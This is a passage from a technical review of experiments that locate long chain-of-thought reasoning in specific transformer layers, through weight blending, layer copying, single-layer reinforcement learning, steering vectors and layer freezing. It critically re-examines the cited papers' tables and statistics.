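The paper concludes that the middle and later layers store most of the thinking pattern, and that no single third of the layers induces any thinking. The second claim doesn't match the table, where the middle third alone gives a ratio of 10.6% and the last third alone gives 31.2%.

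The first claim has better support. Blending the last two-thirds of the layers is enough to reach a thinking ratio of 100%, while blending the first two-thirds, the same number of layers, reaches only 48.1%. The first third still contributes. It produces no thinking sections alone, but adding it to the middle third raises the ratio from 10.6% to 48.1%. Adding it to the last two-thirds raises the score from 69.5 to 80.5, which accounts for 11 of the 34 points between the Instruct model and the full blend.

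Wu and colleagues also didn't test a blend of both the first and last thirds that kept the Instruct weights in the middle third. If that blend also had a ratio near 100%, blending the middle third would not be necessary, and the result would be mainly due to the last third. If the ratio stayed near 31%, the evidence that the middle layers matter would be much stronger.

Using the Thinking model's weights in only the first third of the layers lowered the score by four points compared with plain Instruct and more than doubled the length of answers, to an average of 32,151 tokens. Many of those answers probably ran on without reaching a conclusion. The Thinking model's early layers may produce something that only its later layers can use.

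### Depth and dose

Blending 24 of the 36 layers at 0.8 changes the model by about as much, on average, as blending every layer at 0.53. A uniform blend at 0.5 has a thinking ratio of about 60%, and one at 0.53 would be somewhat higher. Blending only the last two-thirds of the layers at 0.8 gives 100%, so the increase over the uniform blend is due to their position. Blending only the first two-thirds does slightly worse than the uniform blend. This comparison is a rough calculation from Wu and colleagues' two tables, and they don't make it themselves.

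Blending only the last two-thirds of the layers at 0.8 also gives results close to those of a uniform blend at 0.6. Both have a ratio of 100%. The partial blend scores 69.5 and its answers average 13,159 tokens, while the uniform blend scores 71.0 and averages 12,681. The ratio for the first two-thirds corresponds to a uniform coefficient of just under 0.5. The two bands therefore differ by only about 0.1 in equivalent uniform coefficient, but because of the threshold, their ratios differ by 52 percentage points.

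The ratio depends on which layers are blended as well as on the total amount of blending. Blending one third of the layers gives an average coefficient of only 0.27 across the model. Uniform blends have a ratio of 0% at a coefficient of 0.2 and 1.4% at 0.4, but blending only the last third of the layers gives 31.2%, and blending only the middle third gives 10.6%. Blending only the first third gives 0%.

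The same blending coefficient changes some layers more than others. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the Instruct and Thinking weights in each layer and found that it peaks in the middle-to-deep layers, so a coefficient of 0.8 changes those layers more than the early ones. This larger change could explain some of the apparent advantage of later layers. A fairer test would match the norm of the change in each band of layers.

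### What the thinking ratio misses

The thinking ratio detects only the token that closes a thinking section, and a model can deliberate at length without writing that token. In an example Wu and colleagues give from the blend at 0.4, the prompt asks whether the model considers itself smart and allows three fixed replies. The response weighs each option over several sentences, in the same style as the Thinking model, but ends this passage with a marker for tool calls instead of the closing token, so the ratio counts it as a response without thinking.

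Answer lengths suggest that this case isn't isolated. On GPQA-Diamond, the average answer grew from 570 tokens with the Instruct model to 5,634 at a coefficient of 0.4, more than halfway to the Thinking model's 9,114, but the thinking ratio was only 4.0%. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions, the blend at 0.4 wrote about three times as many tokens as the Thinking model, with a ratio of 1.6%. Some of these answers may have been long because the model never produced the token that ends the deliberation. The jump between 0.4 and 0.6 could therefore partly be a change in how the model marks its reasoning, after much of the lengthening has already happened.

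A model can also keep writing the closing tag when its reasoning gets shorter. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, blended R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and used the blends as teachers for smaller models. When they reduced the distilled model's share from 100% to 80%, the teacher's solutions became about half as long and its rate of words such as "wait" fell to a third, but it kept writing the closing tag. At a share of 60%, the tag almost disappeared. For this pair, a test based on the tag alone would have missed most of the change between 100% and 80%.

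In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the plain Instruct model averages 15,097 tokens per answer on AIME 2025, with a thinking ratio of zero. Yang and colleagues measured 8,384 tokens for the same model and competition, so the exact length depends on the test set-up. Both figures are high for a model that supposedly gives short, direct answers. Because this model supplies the other layers and already writes long answers to these problems, the layer table can't show where long reasoning on them comes from.

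The last third of the layers may affect the format of the answer more than the quality of the reasoning. Of the three thirds tested individually, it had the highest thinking ratio, but the middle third scored higher. The last third's answers were also about as long as those of plain Instruct.

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) found a similar split in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on long reasoning in each of six languages, using about 10 billion tokens per language. They then replaced ten consecutive layers of the French model with the same layers from the English model, trying seven positions. Copying layers 13 to 22 raised the average score on French benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%, and the model continued to reason in French. Whenever the copied layers extended above layer 22, the model often stopped reasoning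 in French.

The boundary was slightly lower in the Chinese model, where copying layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English partway through. Stopping at layer 20 prevented this. Copying the middle layers from the German or Chinese model into the French one gave no improvement, so the gain depended on the English model's weights. The experiment shows which layers carry the accuracy advantage and the choice of language, but not which produce long reasoning, because all of these models already reasoned at length. It also suggests that later layers can control how reasoning is written, while middle layers affect how well it works.

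### Blending only the MLPs or only attention

In another test, Wu and colleagues blended all 36 layers at 0.8 but kept the Instruct weights in one type of component. When they left the MLPs unblended, the thinking ratio on AIME 2025 fell from 99.95% to 0.68%. When they left attention unblended, the ratio was still 99.90%, but the mean score fell from 80.5 to 71.5. They conclude that the MLPs make the model think in steps and that attention supplies the knowledge to do so correctly.

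The average blending coefficient across all weights could account for nearly all of this. The MLPs contain 81% of each layer's weights in Llama 3 8B. If the share is similar in Qwen3-4B, the average coefficient is about 0.65 when the blend skips attention and about 0.15 when it skips the MLPs. Uniform blends at similar coefficients, 0.6 and 0.2, had thinking ratios of 100% and 0%. The uniform blend at 0.6 also scored 71.0, almost the same as the blend that skipped attention.

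This doesn't prove that attention and MLP weights are interchangeable, since an average over weights is a crude measure of their influence. But showing that they have different roles would require a control that blends an equal number of each. The comparison between the first two-thirds and the last two-thirds of the layers does hold the number of weights constant.

### What the two Qwen models can show about training

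Wu and colleagues describe the two Qwen models as specialists that Qwen post-trained separately. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues give the sequence of SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning for either model. Qwen used on-policy distillation for smaller Qwen3 models, but that doesn't show which stage created the difference between these two.

Much of the change that post-training made to the weights is probably the same in the Instruct and Thinking models, which suggests that they have a lot of training in common. On Wu and colleagues' measure of relative difference, the two models are 0.027 apart, while they are 0.056 and 0.064 from Qwen3-4B-Base. If they had moved away from the base in unrelated directions, they would be further from each other than from the base.

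Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels anything the two have in common, so the layer test would not show long reasoning that both acquired in a shared stage. The difference is the Thinking model's update minus the Instruct model's update. It is not a weight update in the sense used so far, because neither model is the other's starting point.

The test therefore can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of distillation. The Llama pair comes closer to doing so because its thinking model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is purely distilled. This pair also has a threshold, so a sharp transition doesn't require reinforcement learning in the thinking model's own training. But the layer and module results are for the Qwen pair.

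A blend with Qwen3-4B-Base would be a better starting point for locating the effects of post-training. With all layers at 0.8, this blend also had a thinking ratio of 100% on AIME 2025, although its mean score was 67.7 instead of 80.5. Repeating the layer test with base weights in the remaining layers would show whether the last two-thirds are still enough when the other layers have had no post-training.

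### Copying bands from reasoning models

Copying is the extreme case of blending, with a coefficient of 1 in the chosen layers and 0 elsewhere. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the widest set of copying experiments in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They copied bands of layers from six reasoning models into instruction-tuned models of the same architecture. Three of the reasoning models were R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the other three were Ministral models that had gone through SFT, reinforcement learning and preference training.

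To choose a band, they compared each reasoning model's activations with its base model's on maths problems, and looked for layers whose relationship to the rest of the network had changed most. The bands covered 15% to 35% of the layers. The band was layers 12 to 18 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and layers 15 to 22 of 32 in the Llama model.

Copying these bands raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on 87 problems from MATH500, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Copying non-overlapping bands of the same width lowered accuracy on average. Answers were also longer with the chosen bands than with the non-overlapping ones. In several models, a band that included at least half of the chosen layers worked almost as well, so the boundaries aren't sharp.

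Selecting layers by the size of their weight changes would not have identified these bands. Across twelve comparisons, the median correlation between a layer's relative update norm and the change in its activations was about zero. Bands centred on the largest weight change gave lower mean accuracy than the chosen bands in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

Copying a band of layers improved accuracy much less than distillation did. Lee and colleagues also tested each model once on the 413 MATH500 problems that they hadn't used to choose the bands. For the three distilled donors, the copied band recovered 10% to 21% of the difference in accuracy between the instruction-tuned model and the donor.

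| Architecture | Instruction-tuned model | With copied band | Distilled donor | Share of difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 10% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 17% |

These bands help, but they don't contain most of what distillation added. The instruction-tuned models had their own post-training, so the comparison isn't between a distilled model and its starting point.

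### Copying into the starting model

Two other studies do put distilled weights back into the model that distillation started from. In *OPMD*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distill by training a student to reproduce intermediate activations instead of a teacher's output probabilities. They first train small connecting modules that feed a teacher's activations into a frozen student. They then train the student to produce the resulting activations without the teacher, on text the student generates.

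They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this way, copied some of the trained model's 28 blocks into the original model, and tested the result on problems from the AMC, a school maths competition easier than AIME.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8% | 3,147 |
| Original with distilled blocks 1–7 | 31.9% | 1,785 |
| Original with distilled blocks 8–14 | 34.1% | 1,936 |
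| Original with distilled blocks 15–28 | 23.6% | 2,494 |
| Fully distilled | 40.7% | 2,462 |

Blocks 1 to 7 recovered 66% of the accuracy gain from distillation, blocks 8 to 14 recovered 74%, and blocks 15 to 28 recovered only 34%, despite being twice as many. These shares add up to 174%, so the groups' effects must overlap. Each of the first two groups recovers most of the gain on its own, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to either one.

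This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the Qwen3-4B blends, where the first third of the layers helped only in combination with others. The training method could explain the difference. A loss on one layer's activations sends gradients only to that layer and the ones below it, so the lower blocks get gradients from more of the matched layers than the upper blocks do. The distilled student also writes shorter answers than the original, so the copied blocks improve maths performance without making the reasoning longer.

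Shi and colleagues also compared how the models solved two problems, selected because the fully distilled student did much better on them than the model with blocks 1 to 7. On both, the model with blocks 8 to 14 used solution methods in similar proportions to the full student, while the model with blocks 1 to 7 more often used a different method. The model with blocks 8 to 14 was still less accurate, scoring 62.5% and 31.3% against the full student's 81.3% and 50.0%. The researchers caution that two cases selected this way don't establish that layers specialise.

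In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the attention output matrix between Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Putting the distilled model's matrix into the original model raised accuracy slightly in the middle layers. Putting the original model's matrix into the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to six percentage points in the early and middle layers and made little difference in the later ones.

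The second of these swaps tests necessity, which few other studies do. But each swap changes only about 8% of the weights in one layer and leaves the MLP untouched, so a small drop in accuracy could mean either that the layer matters little or that its important changes are in the other matrices. GSM8K problems also don't need much deliberation, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model still checks its work and backtracks.

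Song and colleagues also replaced distilled matrices with the original ones cumulatively, starting from the bottom of the model. Replacing the first few lowered accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points, and further replacements gradually brought it to the original model's level. They infer that the early layers are critical for distilled reasoning. However, they always replaced the early layers first, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the importance of those layers from the disruption caused by mixing two models. Starting from the top as well would have helped to separate these effects.

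### Why a failed copy is hard to interpret

Layers are trained together, so each one learns to process the output of the layers below it and produce output that the layers above it can use. If some layers are copied into another model, the layers around them may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. The copied layers can then fail to reproduce a behaviour even if they are essential to it in their original model.

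A toy model with two layers shows how copying one layer at a time can mislead. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a constant. Both constants start at 1, so the model turns an input $x$ into $x$. Training changes them to −1 and −3, so the output becomes $3x$. Copying only the first trained layer into the starting model gives $-x$, and copying only the second gives $-3x$. Because both outputs have the wrong sign, a researcher who ran only these two tests might conclude that neither layer had learned anything useful, even though the trained model needs both changes.

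Real models show signs of the same mismatch. When Lee and colleagues copied the chosen band into the Llama model, it still solved 80% of the problems it had solved before. With non-overlapping bands, it still solved only 56%. Some of the other bands may also contain useful changes from distillation, but the damage from copying them could hide any benefit.

Experiments with activations also suggest that compatibility matters. Shi and colleagues fed a larger teacher's activations into a student through a learned mapping. When they trained the mapping to make the teacher's activations numerically close to the student's, it often severely disrupted the output. When they trained it to improve the student's answers, using activations from the same kind of teacher, it produced large gains at several depths. The first mapping's failure therefore doesn't show that the teacher's activations contained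 nothing useful.

Lee and colleagues copied layers 8 to 14 from successive checkpoints of OLMo 3's SFT for reasoning into its base model. The gain on the 87 MATH500 problems reached 14.6 percentage points with the checkpoint at 20,000 steps, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with the two latest checkpoints, even though the donor kept improving on AIME. Mismatch might also explain this drop, because the layers from later checkpoints may have become more dependent on other changes in the donor. The gains varied widely between runs, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

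A successful copy is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the copied layers are enough to improve one particular recipient model. Lee and colleagues copied layers 13 to 18 from a medical Llama model into its instruction-tuned parent, which raised the parent's accuracy on medical exam questions by 6.4 percentage points. Putting the parent's weights into the same layers of the medical model didn't lower its accuracy, so the medical model didn't depend on its own weights there.

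The mismatch between copied and original layers probably also differs between training methods, since reinforcement learning changed weights much less than SFT or distillation did in Shiromani's measurements. Layers that barely changed should usually fit better with the original ones. If a copied band works after reinforcement learning but fails after distillation, the better fit could explain the difference, even if both methods made the changes behind long reasoning at the same depth.

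## Training only some layers

Copied layers can fail in a new model because the layers around them never trained with them. Training a few layers while freezing the rest avoids this, because the trained layers adapt to the frozen ones. In Qwen models, reinforcement learning on a single middle layer can recover most of the improvement from training every layer. This shows only that one layer can be enough, and training every layer may produce the improvement differently. Experiments that freeze one part of a model at a time haven't shown that reinforcement learning needs any particular band of layers.

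### One layer at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran reinforcement learning on one transformer layer at a time and compared the results with training the full model. They summarise each run by its layer contribution, the fraction of the full improvement that the layer recovers when trained in isolation:

$$C_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{start}}}.$$

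Here $A_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's score, $A_{\text{full}}$ is the score after training every layer, and $A_\ell$ is the score after training only layer $\ell$. Suppose a model scores 50% before training and 70% after full training. If training only layer 14 gives 68%, that layer's contribution is 18/20, or 0.9. If training only layer 2 gives 54%, its contribution is 0.2. If training a single layer gave 72%, its contribution would be 1.1.

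The experiments covered seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, trained with GRPO and the related methods Dr. GRPO and GiGPO on tasks that included maths, code and decisions by agents. Training a single layer could recover most of the improvement from training all layers, and sometimes exceeded it. The layers that contributed most were in the middle of the stack, while those near the input and output contributed much less. Layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, algorithms and the two model families.

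This consistency makes it unlikely that the middle-layer peak is an accident of one run, but it also weakens the case that the peak is specific to reasoning. If the same layers do best on maths, code and agent tasks, they may simply be the layers where training most easily changes these models' behaviour. Both model families come from the same developer, so the ranking may not hold for other architectures or pretraining data.

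The contribution ratio is unreliable when full training improves the score only slightly. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points. An error of that size changes the contribution by about 0.1 if full training adds 20 points, but by about 0.5 if it adds only four. In the second case, a contribution above 1 could easily be due to chance.

Layer contribution also measures scores rather than long reasoning. Training one layer might raise accuracy by making the model check its work more often, while training another might raise it by making answers shorter, if the response limit cuts off many of the starting model's answers.

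There is less evidence from other model families. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, applied GRPO with LoRA to three models, including Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and treated the choice of layers and matrices as settings to tune. Their first runs improved about 80% of the scores on maths benchmarks but only 39% of those on multiple-choice benchmarks. New settings improved multiple-choice and coding results, but the team changed both the LoRA set-up and the rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of layers.

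### Why one layer can be enough when training changes them all

The single-layer results seem to conflict with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes similarly sparse changes in nearly every layer. *Sparsity Curse* also describes the changes from reinforcement learning as roughly stable in size regardless of layer depth. (The "intermediate layers" where it finds most changes seem to be all the transformer layers between the embeddings and the output head, rather than a middle band.)

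The two results are compatible, because a layer can be able to produce the whole improvement without doing so when the other layers also train. Imagine a model with 28 layers in which training has to raise some internal quantity by 1. Each layer has one adjustable weight $w_\ell$, which starts at 0 and adds directly to that quantity:

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_{28} = 1.$$

Gradient descent pushes all 28 weights equally, so each ends at 1/28, or about 0.036. If only one layer can train, its weight rises to 1. Every layer then has a contribution of 1.0, although in full training each layer produces only 3.6% of the change. The contributions add up to 28, so they can't be read as shares of the improvement.

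Training all the layers also requires a smaller total update in this example. The update norm is $1/\sqrt{28}$, or about 0.19, compared with 1 when only one layer is trained. Gradient descent spreads the change across the layers because each can contribute, even though any one of them could produce the whole effect alone.

The ranking by Zhang and colleagues shows that real layers aren't interchangeable. But a high contribution still means only that a layer can produce the improvement when trained alone. To test whether the improvement depends on that layer after ordinary training, one would restore the layer's starting weights in the fully trained model. In the toy example, this would remove only 3.6% of the improvement, even though the layer scores perfectly in the single-layer test.

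A low contribution is equally ambiguous, because some layers may learn something useful only when others change too. For example, when Wu and colleagues blended Qwen3-4B models, blending only the first third of the layers produced no thinking sections, but adding that third to the other two-thirds improved accuracy.

### Similar scores from different mechanisms

A layer trained alone can also improve accuracy through a shortcut. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained a single steering vector, which adds the same numbers to the residual stream after one chosen layer at every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this vector has 4,096 entries, while a layer has 218 million weights.

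*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that training steering vectors alone could recover the performance of models fully trained with reinforcement learning on standard maths benchmarks. In a later study, researchers used RLOO on maths problems to train these vectors one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At most layers, a single vector improved the average score on six maths benchmarks, and at many it recovered a substantial part of the gain from full training. Several single-layer vectors matched the model with vectors at all layers when the model always chose the most probable token, but none did when it sampled from the output probabilities.

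Training only a vector at the last layer of the Qwen model closed more than half the gap between the starting model and full training. No layer comes after it, so the vector can only change the scores of possible next tokens. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each of the starting model's prompts, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector.

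The opening word probably leads the frozen model into a kind of answer it could already write, so this result does not show that the last layer contains half of the model's improved reasoning. The effect also depends on the model. In Llama, the last-layer vector mostly promoted "Step" as the first word and recovered only a modest part of the full gain.

The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer worked differently and produced a larger gain. Much of its effect passed through the final layer's MLP, and it changed little about which tokens attended to which. Besides promoting "To", it made words such as "calculations" more likely where the model might otherwise have written "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest this may discourage the model from ending too early.

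They also compared the average change that each vector caused at the end of the network. Vectors from all layers except the last caused similar changes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The change from the last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Yet when the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. Training at different depths can therefore produce similar output changes without using the same internal directions.

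Results varied less with depth for these vectors than for the single layers that Zhang and colleagues trained. This may be partly because a vector can add only a fixed shift, while a trained layer can respond differently to different tokens. The ranking of layers depends partly on the kind of change the experiment allows.

Which layer is best to train may also depend on the training algorithm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used zeroth-order fine-tuning, which perturbs the weights at random and uses the effect on the loss to choose an update, without backpropagation. In LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-8B, training one dominant layer near the start of the network gave better average results than training the whole model the same way. The team attributes this to the layer's high sensitivity to perturbations, whose effects build up through the many layers above it. The tasks also differed from those of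 Zhang and colleagues, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

### Copying and freezing thirds of a vision-language model

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* combines weight comparisons, copying and freezing to study models that work with images and text. It examines three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, which are all based on Qwen models and use SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly refines the middle and late layers, and that these refinements are necessary for its gains. Its results support the first claim only weakly and contradict part of the second.

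The researchers divided the 28-layer language part of the model into early layers (0–9), middle layers (10–18) and late layers (19–27). To find out what these layers did before either training stage, they replaced the activations for one image with those for a slightly different image, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mainly on early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects used early and middle layers. To test reasoning, they skipped individual layers and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500. Accuracy fell most when they skipped late layers. However, the model could generate only 128 tokens per answer, so this test can't show which layers sustain a long chain of thought.

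They also compared attention before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model's reasoning tokens attended more to the image in the middle and late layers, and this held for all three recipes. Attention in the early layers changed little.

The update norms peaked in the middle layers after both SFT and reinforcement learning. The researchers also divided each layer's singular values by the largest one and compared how quickly they declined. In the middle and late layers, the values declined faster for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so more of the update was in a few strong directions. The reinforcement learning update in these comparisons may include the SFT changes too, because the formula subtracts the base model's weights from the trained model's, and elsewhere in the paper "base" means the model before SFT.

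The researchers copied layers from the reinforcement learning model into the SFT model to test the effect of each third. The table gives accuracy on the text-only reasoning test.

| Layers from the reinforcement learning model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Middle | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Late | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 78 | 64 | 84 |
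| Early and late | 73 | 72 | 88 |
| Middle and late | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All | 78 | 62 | 88 |

The researchers emphasise that copying the middle and late thirds together raised the score in all three recipes, by 3, 1 and 4 points. Copying the early and middle thirds did nearly as well, with changes of 0, 4 and 3 points. The test of vision-to-reasoning alignment requires a right answer both from an image and from its written description. On this test, copying the early and middle thirds did slightly better, with gains of 8, 4 and 2 points, compared with 4, 5 and 3 for the middle and late thirds.

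The largest gain in reasoning doesn't fit the conclusion. In the MMR1 recipe, copying only the early third of the reinforcement learning model's layers raised the score from 60 to 79, although the full reinforcement learning model scored only 62. The gain therefore can't be a simple transfer of an ability that the reinforcement learning model already showed on the test. Combining the two models may have removed a problem that lowered both scores, such as difficulty with the answer format, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

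Two of the recipes also produced little improvement that could be traced to particular layers. Reinforcement learning raised the text reasoning score by 0 points in OpenMMReasoner and 2 points in MMR1. Only ReVisual-R1 had a sizeable gain, 7 points, and every combination of copied layers in that recipe improved the score by at least 3 points.

Most of these differences could be sampling error. The reasoning test is MATH500. For two models that score around 80% on all 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points. But all the reasoning scores are whole numbers, while scores from 500 problems should come in steps of 0.2. Unless the researchers rounded them, this suggests a test on about 100 problems, with a standard error of about 5.7 points for the difference. The 19-point gain is about 6.7 standard errors with 500 problems and 3 with 100, so it is hard to dismiss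 even though it is the largest of 18 comparisons. (These estimates treat the two scores as independent. The models answered the same problems, so the actual errors could be smaller.)

In the last experiment, the researchers repeated reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen each time.

| Model | Text reasoning | Vision-to-reasoning alignment | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
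|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 34 | 29 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

The paper's table contradicts its statement that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements. With those layers frozen, the model scored 34 on text reasoning, the same as after ordinary reinforcement learning and 8 points higher than before it. It also kept 6 of the 8 points gained in alignment and most of the small gain on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images. On MathVision, another such benchmark, it scored higher than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its MathVerse score fell below the SFT model's, but so did the scores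 of the models with the early or middle third of layers frozen.

Freezing the middle third gave the highest text reasoning score, 38. This is the opposite of what we would expect if better reasoning required changes in the middle and late layers, but the differences between the frozen models are too small to rank them. At these scores, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points with 500 problems and 6.5 to 7 points with 100. With 100 problems, even the 8-point gain from ordinary reinforcement learning would be about 1.2 standard errors.

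The freezing table also gives very different scores for models that appear in the copying table. OpenMMReasoner's SFT model scored 78 on text reasoning in the copying table and 26 in the freezing table, and its reinforcement learning model scored 78 and 34. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two evaluations must have differed in some important way, possibly in the answer length they allowed.

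The runs with frozen layers used a smaller training set-up, with a batch size of 1, four answers per prompt and at most 2,048 tokens per answer. The ordinary model seems to be the published one, trained with OpenMMReasoner's original recipe. If so, no run used the smaller set-up without freezing layers, and the comparison mixes the effect of freezing with the effects of other differences in training.

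Even a much larger and better controlled experiment of this kind would only partly show where the improvement happens, because when one third of the layers is frozen from the start, the other two can learn to make up for it. The good results with each third frozen suggest that the model has several ways to improve, but they don't show which layers produce the improvement when all of them can change. If freezing a third removed the gain, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning needs to change those layers.

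### Supervised training of selected layers

In SFT, the layers that change most also seem to differ from the best layers to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They describe the layers between 20% and 80% of the model's depth as stable and the final layers as highly sensitive.

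In the 32-billion-parameter model, the similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. This doesn't by itself show that the last layers caused the difference, because the residual stream there also contains the changes made by every earlier layer.

The weight changes are more direct evidence. When the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the update norm was about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last one. These norms cover only the attention matrices, not the MLPs. Rajani and colleagues, by contrast, found a peak in the middle layers after SFT on a smaller OLMo 2 model, which suggests that the starting model or the training data can change where the peak appears.

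Zhao and colleagues then divided the layers into five equal groups and trained LoRA adapters in only some groups, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows the combinations they highlight for GSM8K.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in selected layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | second fifth |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | second to fourth fifths |
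| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | second and third fifths |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers.

The team calls the best group in the 7-billion-parameter model "upper-middle", but in their notation it lies 20% to 40% of the way up from the input, below the middle. The best combination also varies between models, and choosing the highest of several scores tends to exaggerate the advantage. If the team used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the 9.5-point difference in the 7-billion-parameter model is about five standard errors, but the other two differences are less than two.

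The results of a finer test on the 13-billion-parameter model don't fit the proposed range of 20% to 80%. The team trained one tenth of the layers at a time and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting toxic language.

| Tenth of the layers, from the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 45.9% |
| 3 | 46.9% |
| 4 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 47.7% |
| 6 | 47.5% |
| 7 | 45.0% |
| 8 | 42.2% |
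| 9 | 39.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% |

Training the seventh tenth of the layers worked no better than training the first tenth, and training the eighth worked worse, although both are in the supposedly favourable range. The main pattern is a decline in the upper 40% of the network. When the team trained thirds of the layers instead, the middle third was best, but it beat the first third by only 0.7 points.

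Zhao and colleagues also copied layers between the base and SFT models. In one example with the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, copying the first or last 20% of layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and copying middle layers raised it by 0.3. They treat this as support for the middle layers, but effects of one to three questions in a thousand are too small to establish a ranking.

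*DiaBlo* (2025) used a different fine-tuning method, which trains only certain blocks within each weight matrix. It also found that training only the upper layers gave the worst results, but it found no disadvantage to training only the early ones. Llama 3 8B reached the following accuracy on GSM8K when only one quarter of its layers could change.

| Trained layers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.7% |
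| 8–15 | 58.9% |
| 16–23 | 40.5% |
| 24–31 | 31.6% |

The first quarter slightly outperformed the second, so the advantage of the second fifth in OLMo 2 doesn't hold for SFT in general. A change to one layer can influence every layer above it, and the upper layers have few layers above them. This would explain why training only the upper layers works badly in both experiments. It wouldn't explain why the first fifth did badly in OLMo 2, or why Zhang and colleagues found that layers near the input contributed little in reinforcement learning.

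*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) similarly found that, across many fine-tuned models, weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but the changes most strongly correlated with better performance were about 60% of the way up. This correlation doesn't show that changes at that depth caused the improvement, since models that learned more could differ there for other reasons.

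None of these SFT experiments tests distillation of long reasoning, because GSM8K needs only short solutions and ToxiGen isn't a reasoning test. No published study appears to have trained single layers, or each of several equal-sized bands of layers, on long reasoning traces and compared the results with full distillation. The freezing runs by Rajani and colleagues come closest because they used answers from DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't compare bands at different depths.

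The single-layer results from reinforcement learning may not carry over to distillation. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, so training one layer can be enough if it makes the model more likely to begin a kind of solution it can already produce. SFT on R1's traces trains the model to predict thousands of tokens in another model's style, which may require changes that one layer can't make. A direct test would train separate bands of layers, all of equal width, on the same traces and measure answer length, checking and backtracking as well as accuracy. Restoring the starting weights of one band at a time in a fully distilled model would then show whether ordinary distillation relies on the same layers.

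## Removing layers and reading activations

Most experiments on finished models remove whole layers or read and alter activations, rather than restoring starting weights. A few layers are critical for maths, but they are the same layers before and after training. Activation studies of one distilled model suggest that two separate bands of layers control thinking length. Steering experiments show a large difference between reinforcement learning and distillation, but so far only at one depth.

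### Removing one layer at a time

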